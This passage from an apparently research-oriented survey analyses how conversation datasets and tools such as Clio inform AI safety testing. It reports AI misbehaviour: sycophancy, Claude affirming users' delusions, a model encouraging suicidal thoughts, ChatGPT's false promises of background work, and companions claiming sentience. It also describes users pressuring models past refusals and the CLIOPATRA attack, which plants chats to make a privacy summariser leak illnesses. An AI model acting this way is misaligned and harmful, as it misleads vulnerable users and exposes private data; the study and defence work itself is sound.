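Outside researchers often use public collections of conversations instead of company data. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two of them, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors try out different models. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in each collection and on Claude.ai, but the other uses were quite different. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS had more conversations that explicitly tested what the models could do and what they would refuse.

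The choice of dataset can change how much pressure a model appears to face, even if people treat the model the same way. A developer that treated LMSYS as typical use would conclude that the public probes its models' limits more than Claude's users did. If it used WildChat instead, it could spend much of its testing on image prompts that its own users rarely send.

Newer collections have the same problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) joins a later version of WildChat with ShareChat, a set of conversations that people posted publicly. The paper cautions that differences between the two combine the effects of how the data was collected, where the users live and which model versions they used. People may also be more likely to post a conversation that is funny, impressive or alarming than a dull one.

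A research panel avoids some of this, because people join before anyone knows what they will ask. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a panel of about 74,000 people in the United States. A language model assigned each conversation one of 28 main subjects based on the user's side. Health was the most common subject at 10.2%, ahead of work and image-making.

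When the Rutgers researchers instead had a classifier check every conversation for health content, including emotional support, the share rose to 22%. Both figures are valid because they measure different things. If a user asks for help with a letter to an employer and mentions panic attacks halfway through, the conversation's main subject is work, but a tester worried about mental health would want to count it. Emotional support made up a fifth of that 22%, or about 4% of all conversations. This is roughly twice the share that Chatterji and colleagues found for relationships and personal reflection, although the definitions, countries and dates all differ.

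### Companies choose what to count

Even with better labels, outsiders could not verify any of the company figures. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026), an MIT Technology Review article. Researchers quoted there object that companies release only the data they want the public to see. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 conversations from seven earlier datasets. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and come from about 5,000 people who used 52 models and agreed to share their chats.

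The project also tested how much a company's filtering choices can affect usage results. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports that the Economic Index's filters would exclude 48% of the Observatory's collection. The excluded conversations were disproportionately about health, relationships, harassment, hate, sex and illegal activity, all subjects that safety testers care about. Filtering also inflates the shares of the topics it leaves in. If coding were 20% of all conversations and none of it were excluded, it would appear to be 0.20/0.52, or about 38%, of the filtered set.

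This means that a subject's absence from the Economic Index is weak evidence that people don't bring it to Claude. It does not mean that Anthropic leaves out 48% of Claude's traffic, because the Observatory's users and models are different. An index of economic activity also has a good reason to concentrate on work. The Observatory does support one of the contrasts in the company data, since it also found that Anthropic's models attracted more coding.

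Anthropic partly accepts the criticism. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies' analyses often answer their own questions rather than those of outside researchers, and adds that public datasets lean towards casual use. Google has since published similar counts from a study of 15 million conversations, which Nordqvist (2026) describes in *What Google's new AI study tells us*. The study adds a third product to compare but is no more independent than the earlier ones.

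For ChatGPT, the Rutgers panel now provides much of the outside check that Reuel found missing, although it begins just as the period covered by Chatterji and colleagues ends. Claude has no public equivalent of that size. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* counts 129,584 ShareChat conversations, of which only 911 are with Claude.

### From a task mix to a test plan

Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, argues that the risk a bad answer poses to society depends on how many people really send the prompt. In symbols, the overall failure rate is

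R = Σₖ wₖrₖ,

where wₖ is the share of real use that falls into category k and rₖ is the failure rate within it. Usage studies estimate w, and tests estimate r. This works for harms that add up over many users. It is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, where one successful request could matter even if it were a billionth of the traffic.

The formula helps a tester find uses that have too few test prompts. If a developer drew 1,000 test prompts in proportion to ChatGPT's use, about four would involve games or role-play. Passing all four would be weak evidence, because a model that failed half the time would do so about once in 16 attempts. Yet games and role-play make up about 0.4% of messages, or 4 million in every billion. The developer would do better to test several hundred role-plays and then weight the result by that 0.4% share when calculating R.

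Correct weights are not enough, however, because rₖ also depends on how users behave within a category. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 people with a health question ask it once, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer. The other ten keep pressing for a drug dose that the model has declined to give, and each has a 1 in 10 chance. The expected number of dangerous answers is 990 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.1, or about 1.1, and the ten persistent users account for more than 90% of it. A test with exactly the right share of health questions, each asked once, would predict 0.1, which is too low by a factor of 11, and the topic labels would not reveal the error.

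Some labels describe the model's behavior rather than the user's. The first Economic Index paper found that active listening was the second most common skill in Claude's conversations, and attributed this to Claude's habit of rephrasing requests and asking questions, not to people looking for a listener. If a classifier reads both sides of a conversation, a new model with different habits can change the results even when users behave as before.

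Researchers can choose to label behaviour directly. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* has 17 facets, of which four concern friction between the user and Claude and one concerns politeness. The Rutgers team did something similar for politics, which came up in 7.8% of ChatGPT conversations. Only 19% of the political conversations contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answers. In 80% of disputes over an answer, the user mainly asserted a view they already held. Users asked for evidence in just 0.22% of political conversations. A tester who wanted a realistic political argument would therefore write a user who insists on an opinion, and seldom one who asks for sources.

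## Pressure from sincere users: vulnerability, deference and frustration

People who confide in a chatbot, insist on an opinion or ask it to decide for them add to the pressure on a deployed model, even though they are not attacking it. The reply that would please them most is often flattery or an instruction, and a model trained to be helpful may give it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured how often this happens in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

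### Measuring disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk of a conversation having one of these effects.

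Suppose a man suspects his wife is hiding money. If Claude has heard only his side and tells him she definitely is, the conversation has reality distortion potential. If he asks whether she is a bad person and leaves the verdict to Claude, it has value judgment distortion potential. If Claude writes the message that ends the marriage and he sends it unchanged, it has action distortion potential. These labels do not depend on whether Claude was right about the wife. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power to mislead patients, which always exists to some degree but which the doctor might never use.

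They also rated four "amplifying factors", which do not disempower anyone by themselves but might make it more likely:

- authority projection, or treating the AI as a superior whose judgment is final
- attachment, such as treating it as a romantic partner
- reliance and dependency, or needing it to get through the day
- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or social isolation

The analysis had four stages. First, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that had little to do with disempowerment, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think a model should empower such people. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. Second, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from none to severe on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, it also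 checked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret. Third, it summarised the relevant behaviour, and fourth, the researchers clustered the summaries as in Clio.

Because it excludes malicious users, this is one of the few large studies of pressure from sincere users alone. But the filter was imperfect. One cluster of people who let Claude script their messages included "fraudulent operations", and another consisted of requests for news articles that would evade AI detectors. The published counts combine conversations removed for malice with those removed as irrelevant, so readers can't tell how common sincere pressure is compared with attacks.

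To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. But if moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe, as the ratings suggest, a one-level error that mistakes one moderate case in ten for severe would inflate the severe count by about half. In a separate check, the first-stage filter wrongly removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential, which would make the counts too low.

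### Rare overall, common in personal conversations

Anthropic gives approximate rates for each scale in its summary of the study:

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
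| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 conversations with severe reality distortion potential and about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user each day. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about three with a severely vulnerable user, and would have a 47% chance of including none with severe reality distortion potential.

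The risk is highest in conversations on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, they had typically sent a message Claude wrote and later regretted it. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, since someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to tell Claude.

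### Masters, prophets and partners

The clusters include personas that a tester might not think to invent. Among users who projected authority onto Claude, most cast it as an expert or mentor. Others called it "Master", described themselves as its servant or pet, and asked permission to eat or sleep. Some addressed it as a god, a parent or a husband. The second most common group did the reverse and made Claude call them master, although the classifier was not supposed to flag these users.

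Other users asked Claude to confirm that they were prophets, time travellers or "Galactic Commanders", and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". They treated each confirmation as proof and came back with a larger claim. People who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them followed the same pattern. In most clusters involving reality distortion, the problem grew worse as the conversation went on. When people wanted moral verdicts, it usually stayed at the same level, because they kept asking for the same kind of judgment.

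Users attached to Claude most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner. Some kept files of shared memories and anniversary dates so they could restore the relationship in a new chat. The great majority were attached to the AI itself, not to a character they had created, so a test that only asked the model to play a fictional girlfriend would miss most of them. A test with one question per conversation would miss even more, since many of these conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of messages.

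The cluster descriptions are rough guides. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that some were not entirely faithful to the conversations behind them.

Researchers outside the companies often can't see how a persona was set up. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyzes 145 of the 553 conversations that users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI donated, after excluding very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The donated transcripts don't include the settings behind each character. If a companion declares its love, a reader can't tell whether the model drifted into it or the character's designer asked for it.

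### Users liked these conversations

Claude.ai users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares it with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same disempowerment ratings to more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. It stayed above average when they had come to believe something false, probably because they didn't know it was false.

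This creates a risk for developers who train on user approval. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not much change how common such answers were. The preference model therefore didn't favour them as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest, but it didn't penalise them either.

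In the same feedback data, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal conversations can't fully explain the increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over several months, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any model.

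They warn that the people who leave feedback may have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 600 complaints about simple errors and 20 disempowering exchanges. If a better model halves the complaints, 700 rated conversations remain, and the disempowering share rises from 2% to 2.9% even though there are still 20 such exchanges. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The trend is a reason to repeat the measurement on ordinary traffic, but it does not show that pressure on Claude increased.

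### What the user brings and what the model does

Anthropic concludes that the problem comes from people "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude obliging them. The study only partly supports this split between the user's part and Claude's, because its measures don't fully separate the two. The amplifying factors describe the user, and reality distortion potential mainly describes Claude's replies. But under the rating instructions, reality distortion counts as less severe when the user argues back, so the same false reply can get different ratings. The value and action scales largely measure how much the user delegates.

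This overlap also complicates one of the main findings, that disempowerment potential rises with each amplifying factor. Someone who tells Claude that they trust only its ethical guidance scores highly on both authority projection and value judgment distortion potential, so part of the correlation follows from the definitions. More fundamentally, the study can't show how another model would have answered the same person, which would require holding either the user or the model fixed.

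In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery, by asking models the same questions with different information about the user. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas with and without this history. A judge model checked whether the advice acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking. When the models received a short profile of the user, like those that chatbots store as memory, sycophancy rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

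Familiarity can thus act as pressure even when the user is not in crisis, but the strength of the effect depends on the model. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic even after an artificial conversation unrelated to the user, so a long context alone may cause some of the effect. Tests that start each conversation without prior context would miss the effects of both familiarity and context length.

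There is also evidence of what emotional conversations do inside a model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three open models as they behaved normally and as they played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction,

v = (average activity as the assistant) − (average activity in other roles),

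and projecting the activity during a reply onto v shows how close the model is to its usual assistant character. The researchers then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant character when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature, although none of these users was trying to break the model. In one case study, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

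Models that had drifted further from the assistant persona gave harmful answers more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Drift alone doesn't make a model harmful, since an angel persona is about as far from the assistant as a demon persona. The experiment used assigned roles followed by openly harmful questions, so it doesn't directly measure the danger to a distressed user. The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, which suggests that a single message can matter as much as a long build-up. These were fairly small open models, and newer ones may drift less.

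In real chat logs, both users and chatbots express romantic interest. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages, mostly with GPT-4o, from the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Part of this association probably reflects users whose chats were romantic throughout. Because the study selected people who had been harmed, its logs show what severe cases look like but not how common they are.

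### Pushback on advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers disagreement, a milder form of pressure. In a sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, about 6% of users wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these advice conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The sycophancy rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not.

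Anthropic suggests pushback as one reason for sycophancy in conversations about relationships, where it occurred in 21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. But if pushback has the same effect on every subject, the published rates imply that the extra 6 percentage points would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point (0.06 × 9 percentage points). Either pushback has a much larger effect when the subject is a partner, or something else matters more, such as hearing only one side of the story.

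Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial training conversations for Claude Opus 4.7. It then tested the model by having it continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so the new training data may not account for all of the improvement. The test also starts from conversations that already contain sycophancy, so its failure rates don't estimate how common sycophancy is in general use.

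### Frustration as a search signal

Some users push back because the model has failed them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses their reactions to find failures that nobody thought to test for. A reasoning model reads past ChatGPT conversations from people who allow this use of their data and looks for places where the user's mood gets worse. It then judges whether ChatGPT caused the change, and OpenAI clusters the results.

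In one case, a user felt an earthquake and asked where it had been centred. ChatGPT named the wrong earthquake and repeated the mistake each time the user questioned it. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and kept giving delivery times, then admitted to the frustrated user hours later that it couldn't do the work. The first false promise caused the user's impatience, which then put pressure on the model to make another. A tester who copied only the impatient messages would miss the false promise that caused them.

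Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This makes them a good place to start looking, but it doesn't mean that they contain most of the breaches. If mood worsened in a tenth of conversations, and breaches were twice as common there as elsewhere, those conversations would contain

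(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 18%

of all conversations with breaches. The other 82% would be in chats where the user seemed no less happy than before.

Many failures pass without complaint. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, excluding those marked adversarial or explicit. In 79% of the conversations where the AI failed, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was plainly visible in only 12%, and the rest were mixed. These figures exaggerate the problem, because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no chance to react. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. They also found that most failures by 2026 models were invisible, but this was almost inevitable because they tested those models only on single messages.

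Searching for worsening moods is also a poor way to find the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues. A user may be delighted to be told he is a prophet, and people who had adopted false beliefs kept giving Claude good ratings. To find these cases, a developer has to check conversations in which the user seems satisfied.

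## Outside researchers, Claude usage data and the dispute over privacy

Anthropic chose the questions in most of the Claude studies described so far. In spring 2026 it let three outside institutions choose their own: Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Each analysed about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

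The pilot produced one of the few public figures on how often Claude's users act with hostile intent. It also intensified the dispute over whether Clio protects the privacy of the people whose conversations it summarises.

### How the pilot worked

Anthropic chose groups it already knew that had expertise it lacked. Work began in February 2026. Each group proposed research questions and turned them into facets, with technical help from Anthropic's Societal Impacts team. The groups tested the facets on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and revised them. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final versions on its own servers. Its staff read every cluster name and description before sharing the results with the groups, which then had about 60 days to write them up.

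Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai, while METR studied sessions with Claude Code. All the conversations came from Free, Pro and Max accounts in April and May 2026. The pilot left out business customers and software that calls Claude directly, so it can't show what pressure those customers' own agents put on the model.

The collaboration agreements let Anthropic review the work on only four grounds: user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method but had no say over the conclusions. It also published the data the groups received, so others can check the groups' reasoning.

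These terms prevent Anthropic from vetoing an embarrassing finding. But the company still drew the sample, ran the analysis and decided which clusters to withhold. The pilot therefore only partly addresses researchers' complaint to Guo that nobody independent can corroborate the companies' figures.

### Rehearsing on different conversations

Anthropic's researchers refine the wording of a facet many times over several weeks. Outside researchers could not do this with Claude's conversations, because each round would have required another privacy review. They used WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations and check whether the model had labelled them correctly.

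For each facet, the Stanford team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those from Claude Haiku 4.5. At first, the labels matched only 56% of the time. The team then rewrote the model's instructions until all the labels matched. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* reports this as 100% accuracy, but the team had tuned the instructions on the same conversations. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

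The team also ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. It calculated

H / log K,

where H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and K is the number of categories. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. The facet on whether friction was productive scored 0.75. This shows that the model used the different categories, but not that it used them correctly. A classifier that picked answers at random would score close to 1.

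WildChat also leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had distorted the clusters. Errors like this are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

### Early findings about pressure

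The Stanford team found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. Most of it came from vague requests, mistakes by Claude, or a combination of the two. The team attributed only 0.6% of the friction cases to adversarial intent. That is about 0.3% of all conversations (0.006 × 0.497), or roughly 750 in the sample.

This figure probably leaves out many attacks, because an attack that Claude went along with at once would cause no friction. But the model may also have misclassified some frustrated users as hostile, and the ten-conversation check was far too small to rule this out.

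Claude also described what users did after friction. In one cluster, people tried to push past refusals by claiming urgency or authority, raising the emotional stakes or applying social pressure. A red team could build test conversations from this list. It would also need conversations in which the user is right to object, since 81.5% of the conversations in which users challenged Claude's reasoning had productive outcomes, and a model that had learned to resist all pushback would do badly in those.

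The study can also help researchers decide how long such tests should be. Conversations with the highest stakes averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial tasks. Among conversations with a task the model could assess, 56% involved work that affected other people, was hard to undo or carried high costs.

The other two groups have released only early results. Oxford found that Claude's refusals and disagreement tended to occur in the same conversations as pushback from users, but this doesn't show which came first. METR's estimates suggest that newer models save programmers more time, but are not about adversarial pressure.

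### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic shared most of the clusters about misuse with the outside groups, but redacted those that described how users got around its safeguards rather than what users were trying to do. The redacted clusters would be the most useful to a red team.

| Study | Open-ended clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
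| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Some of these clusters may not have concerned evasion, because the reviewers also looked for privacy and quality problems. The Oxford figures exclude the facet that Anthropic removed entirely.

In the Stanford study, the affected clusters were on average more than twice as large as a typical cluster (4.28 / 1.9 ≈ 2.3). They covered about 14 times as many conversations as the team's 0.3% estimate for adversarial friction, which would be much too low if most of those conversations did concern evasion. But a cluster's name tends to reflect its worst members, so many of these conversations may have been harmless.

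Anthropic and Stanford also describe the removal differently. Anthropic describes redacting or removing clusters, while the Stanford team writes that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total, and that all the published statistics cover only the remaining conversations. If Stanford's description is accurate, the estimate of adversarial intent leaves out many of the conversations a tester would most want to count.

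Withholding the methods is reasonable, since a published list would help future attackers. Anthropic could still publish the number of conversations and accounts in each cluster about evasion. That would give testers a rough idea of how common evasion was without showing them how anyone did it.

### Counting with fixed answers

In its guidance to the three groups, Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions overstate harm, that the published accuracy figures cover only topics, and that clusters should not be used to estimate prevalence. Cluster sizes are even less reliable because Anthropic merges clusters that are too small to publish, so one cluster may combine unrelated activities. They are also less reliable because each conversation counts towards only one cluster per facet, though about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

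It recommends measuring prevalence with categorical classifiers, which apply the same multiple-choice question to every conversation. A tester studying persistence could ask what the user did after a refusal, with the options "there was no refusal", "accepted it", "rephrased the request" and "applied pressure". Because the categories stay the same from run to run, the tester can compare results from March with those from June.

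Classifiers also make mistakes, which matter most when the behaviour is rare. Let p be the true share of conversations with the behaviour, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags. The measured share is then

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose that 0.2% of users really apply pressure, and that the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It will report about 0.68%, more than three times the true rate. A researcher who knows s and f can correct for this by solving for p:

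p = (q − f) / (s − f).

However, a small error in f changes the corrected estimate a lot. If the researcher estimates f at 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the corrected estimate falls from 0.2% to about 0.09%. Measuring f that precisely requires thousands of hand-labelled conversations from the same population, and outside researchers can't read any of Claude's. Categorical classifiers solve the problem of shifting clusters, but somebody with access to the conversations still has to check the classifiers' accuracy.

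### An audit and an attack

Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from it. The lab had two weeks, all the clusters due for publication, and $1,000 of Claude credits. Anthropic asked it to act as a "motivated intruder", the British data protection regulator's term for a competent person who will use any publicly available resource to identify someone. Success could mean linking a named person to a conversation, learning a sensitive fact about a small group, or uncovering a company's unannounced plans.

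The Imperial team achieved none of these, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description kept distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to change how Claude writes the descriptions and to require more users per cluster.

The audit is good evidence that someone who only reads the published clusters would struggle to identify anyone. The Imperial team could not test attacks in which someone also puts conversations into the system, because it received the clusters after Anthropic had drawn the sample.

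Annamalai and colleagues tested that kind of attack in CLIOPATRA, which they will present at the NeurIPS 2026 conference. They attacked a local copy of Clio that they had built, not Anthropic's own system. They added an artificial chat to a set of 1,000 WildChat conversations. In it, a user mentioned their age, gender, symptoms and an illness. They also planted chats designed to make the system reveal the illness in a cluster description. They repeated this for 100 such users. The attacker knew each user's age, gender and one symptom, had a list of 47 possible diseases, and knew how the system worked.

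The results depended heavily on which family of language models ran the copy:

| Models running the copy of Clio | Cases in which the attacker named a disease | Correct when named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, a family of open models that Clio's instructions were not designed for. The figure for Claude is a better guide to Anthropic's system, but even there the attacker was right in all 17 cases. When the attacker had to guess every time, the best attack on the Claude version identified the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a model that used only the known details.

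Even before any attack, Claude Haiku 3 kept the illness in 49% of its summaries and the user's gender in 53%, despite instructions to omit private details. The auditor that checks the cluster descriptions rejected none of the 163 from which the researchers had confidently extracted an illness. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information.

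This result is consistent with the auditor's 98% accuracy in Anthropic's own test, because the two tests used different definitions of privacy. The auditor looks for details that would identify someone to a stranger. CLIOPATRA's attacker already knows something about the victim, as a relative, colleague or employer would, and needs only the missing fact.

### Is the attack practical?

Anthropic accepts in its threat model that an attacker could plant conversations, but considers this far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster, and pass automated and human review.

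Random sampling is the strongest part of this defence. In the CLIOPATRA experiments, the victim's chat was always in the data. A real study that samples one conversation in 200 would miss any particular chat 99.5% of the time, and the attack would then fail whatever else the attacker did.

Larger samples also help protect privacy. With the Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms extracted 26% of illnesses from a dataset of 1,000 chats, 8% from 10,000 and 2% from 100,000. The last figure is two victims out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 7%. The pilot's samples were two and a half times the size of the largest dataset tested.

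Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy has to hold for everyone, not just the average user, and that the attacker was still right about both victims. They also argue that the pilot makes the attack easier, because outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design before it runs and could plant conversations to suit it. They think Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert a great many conversations, perhaps millions, and they cite Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report as evidence that malicious actors routinely do this. They also disguised the attack to get past human reviewers. The disguised version worked almost as often as the original on the Claude models, but they did not test it on actual reviewers.

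Anthropic considered the risk that a malicious researcher would write a harmful question, and the risk that an outsider who doesn't know about the study would plant conversations. It did not consider a malicious researcher who plants conversations. Such a researcher would have had time to do so, since the partnerships began in February and the sampled conversations date from April and May. Anthropic could close most of this gap by sampling only conversations that took place before a researcher proposed the study.

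Planted conversations could also distort a measurement without exposing anyone. Somebody could flood Claude with a particular kind of request to make it look more common than it was. Anthropic discounts this risk for the same practical reasons, and treats it as a problem of research integrity rather than privacy. It would also be a safety problem for a developer that based its tests on usage data.

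### What a minimum cluster size hides

Requiring more conversations or users per cluster is a simple way to improve privacy. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on 3,000 artificial conversations, many of which contained planted traceable strings such as fake email addresses. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained such strings leaked at least one. When Mehta published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used a program to delete anything that looked like an identifier, none of the planted strings leaked.

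This is weak evidence about Clio, which paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them. The defence also had an unfair advantage, because the program had the format of the planted strings in advance. Mehta did not test the minimum cluster size on its own. It would not have been enough, because a cluster of 25 conversations can still expose one person's email address.

The experiment is more useful for showing what a minimum cluster size removes. The minimum cut the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32, but the remaining clusters contained 93% of the planted strings. Since Mehta had scattered the strings at random, the lost clusters probably held about 7% of the conversations. A minimum size therefore removes little of the traffic but much of its variety. This hardly matters to an economist who wants to know the most common uses of AI, but it matters to a tester, who is often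 looking for uncommon ones.

Anthropic does not publish its own minimum, so suppose it is 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000. The rarest behaviour that could form a publishable cluster would then occur in

50 / 250,000 = 1 in 5,000

conversations. Anything rarer would typically stay hidden, even if Clio grouped every instance perfectly. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in the sample and be dropped, although a billion conversations would contain 100,000 instances of it.

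Because sampling is random, even a behaviour that occurs in exactly 1 in 5,000 conversations would reach the minimum only about half the time. To have a 95% chance, it would have to occur in about 1 in 4,000. Of the problems Sharma and colleagues measured, severe reality distortion potential (1 in 1,300) would usually be visible, but severe action distortion potential (1 in 6,000) usually would not.

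A larger sample of 2.5 million conversations, with the same minimum, would lower the limit to 1 in 50,000, provided that Clio also made enough clusters to separate rare behaviour from common behaviour. Clio would still not reveal an attack by two or three very persistent people, because of the minimum number of accounts.

### What a formal guarantee costs

Differential privacy would protect people even from attackers nobody had thought of. *Urania* describes a differentially private system built by researchers at Google. Like Clio, the system places similar conversations near one another, but it finds the centres of the clusters with an algorithm that adds random noise. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that seem too small. The system samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a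 list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a description of the cluster using only the most common keywords.

The model that writes the description never sees a conversation or a summary of one, so a planted instruction can't make it repeat somebody's secrets. Each noisy step uses up part of the privacy allowance ε, and the total is

ε = ε(clusters) + ε(keywords) + ε(sizes).

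Choosing the list of keywords privately adds another 1 in the main experiments. The researchers ran the system on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared it with a simplified, non-private version of Clio:

| Setting | ε for clusters | ε for keywords | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% |
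| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the private settings to 300 at the strongest, mainly because the noisy clustering produced fewer centres and put some of them where there were no conversations. The keyword counts are also noisy. Because each conversation can contribute five keywords, the noise has a typical size of about 7 when the keyword allowance is 1, which is enough to hide a keyword that only four people used.

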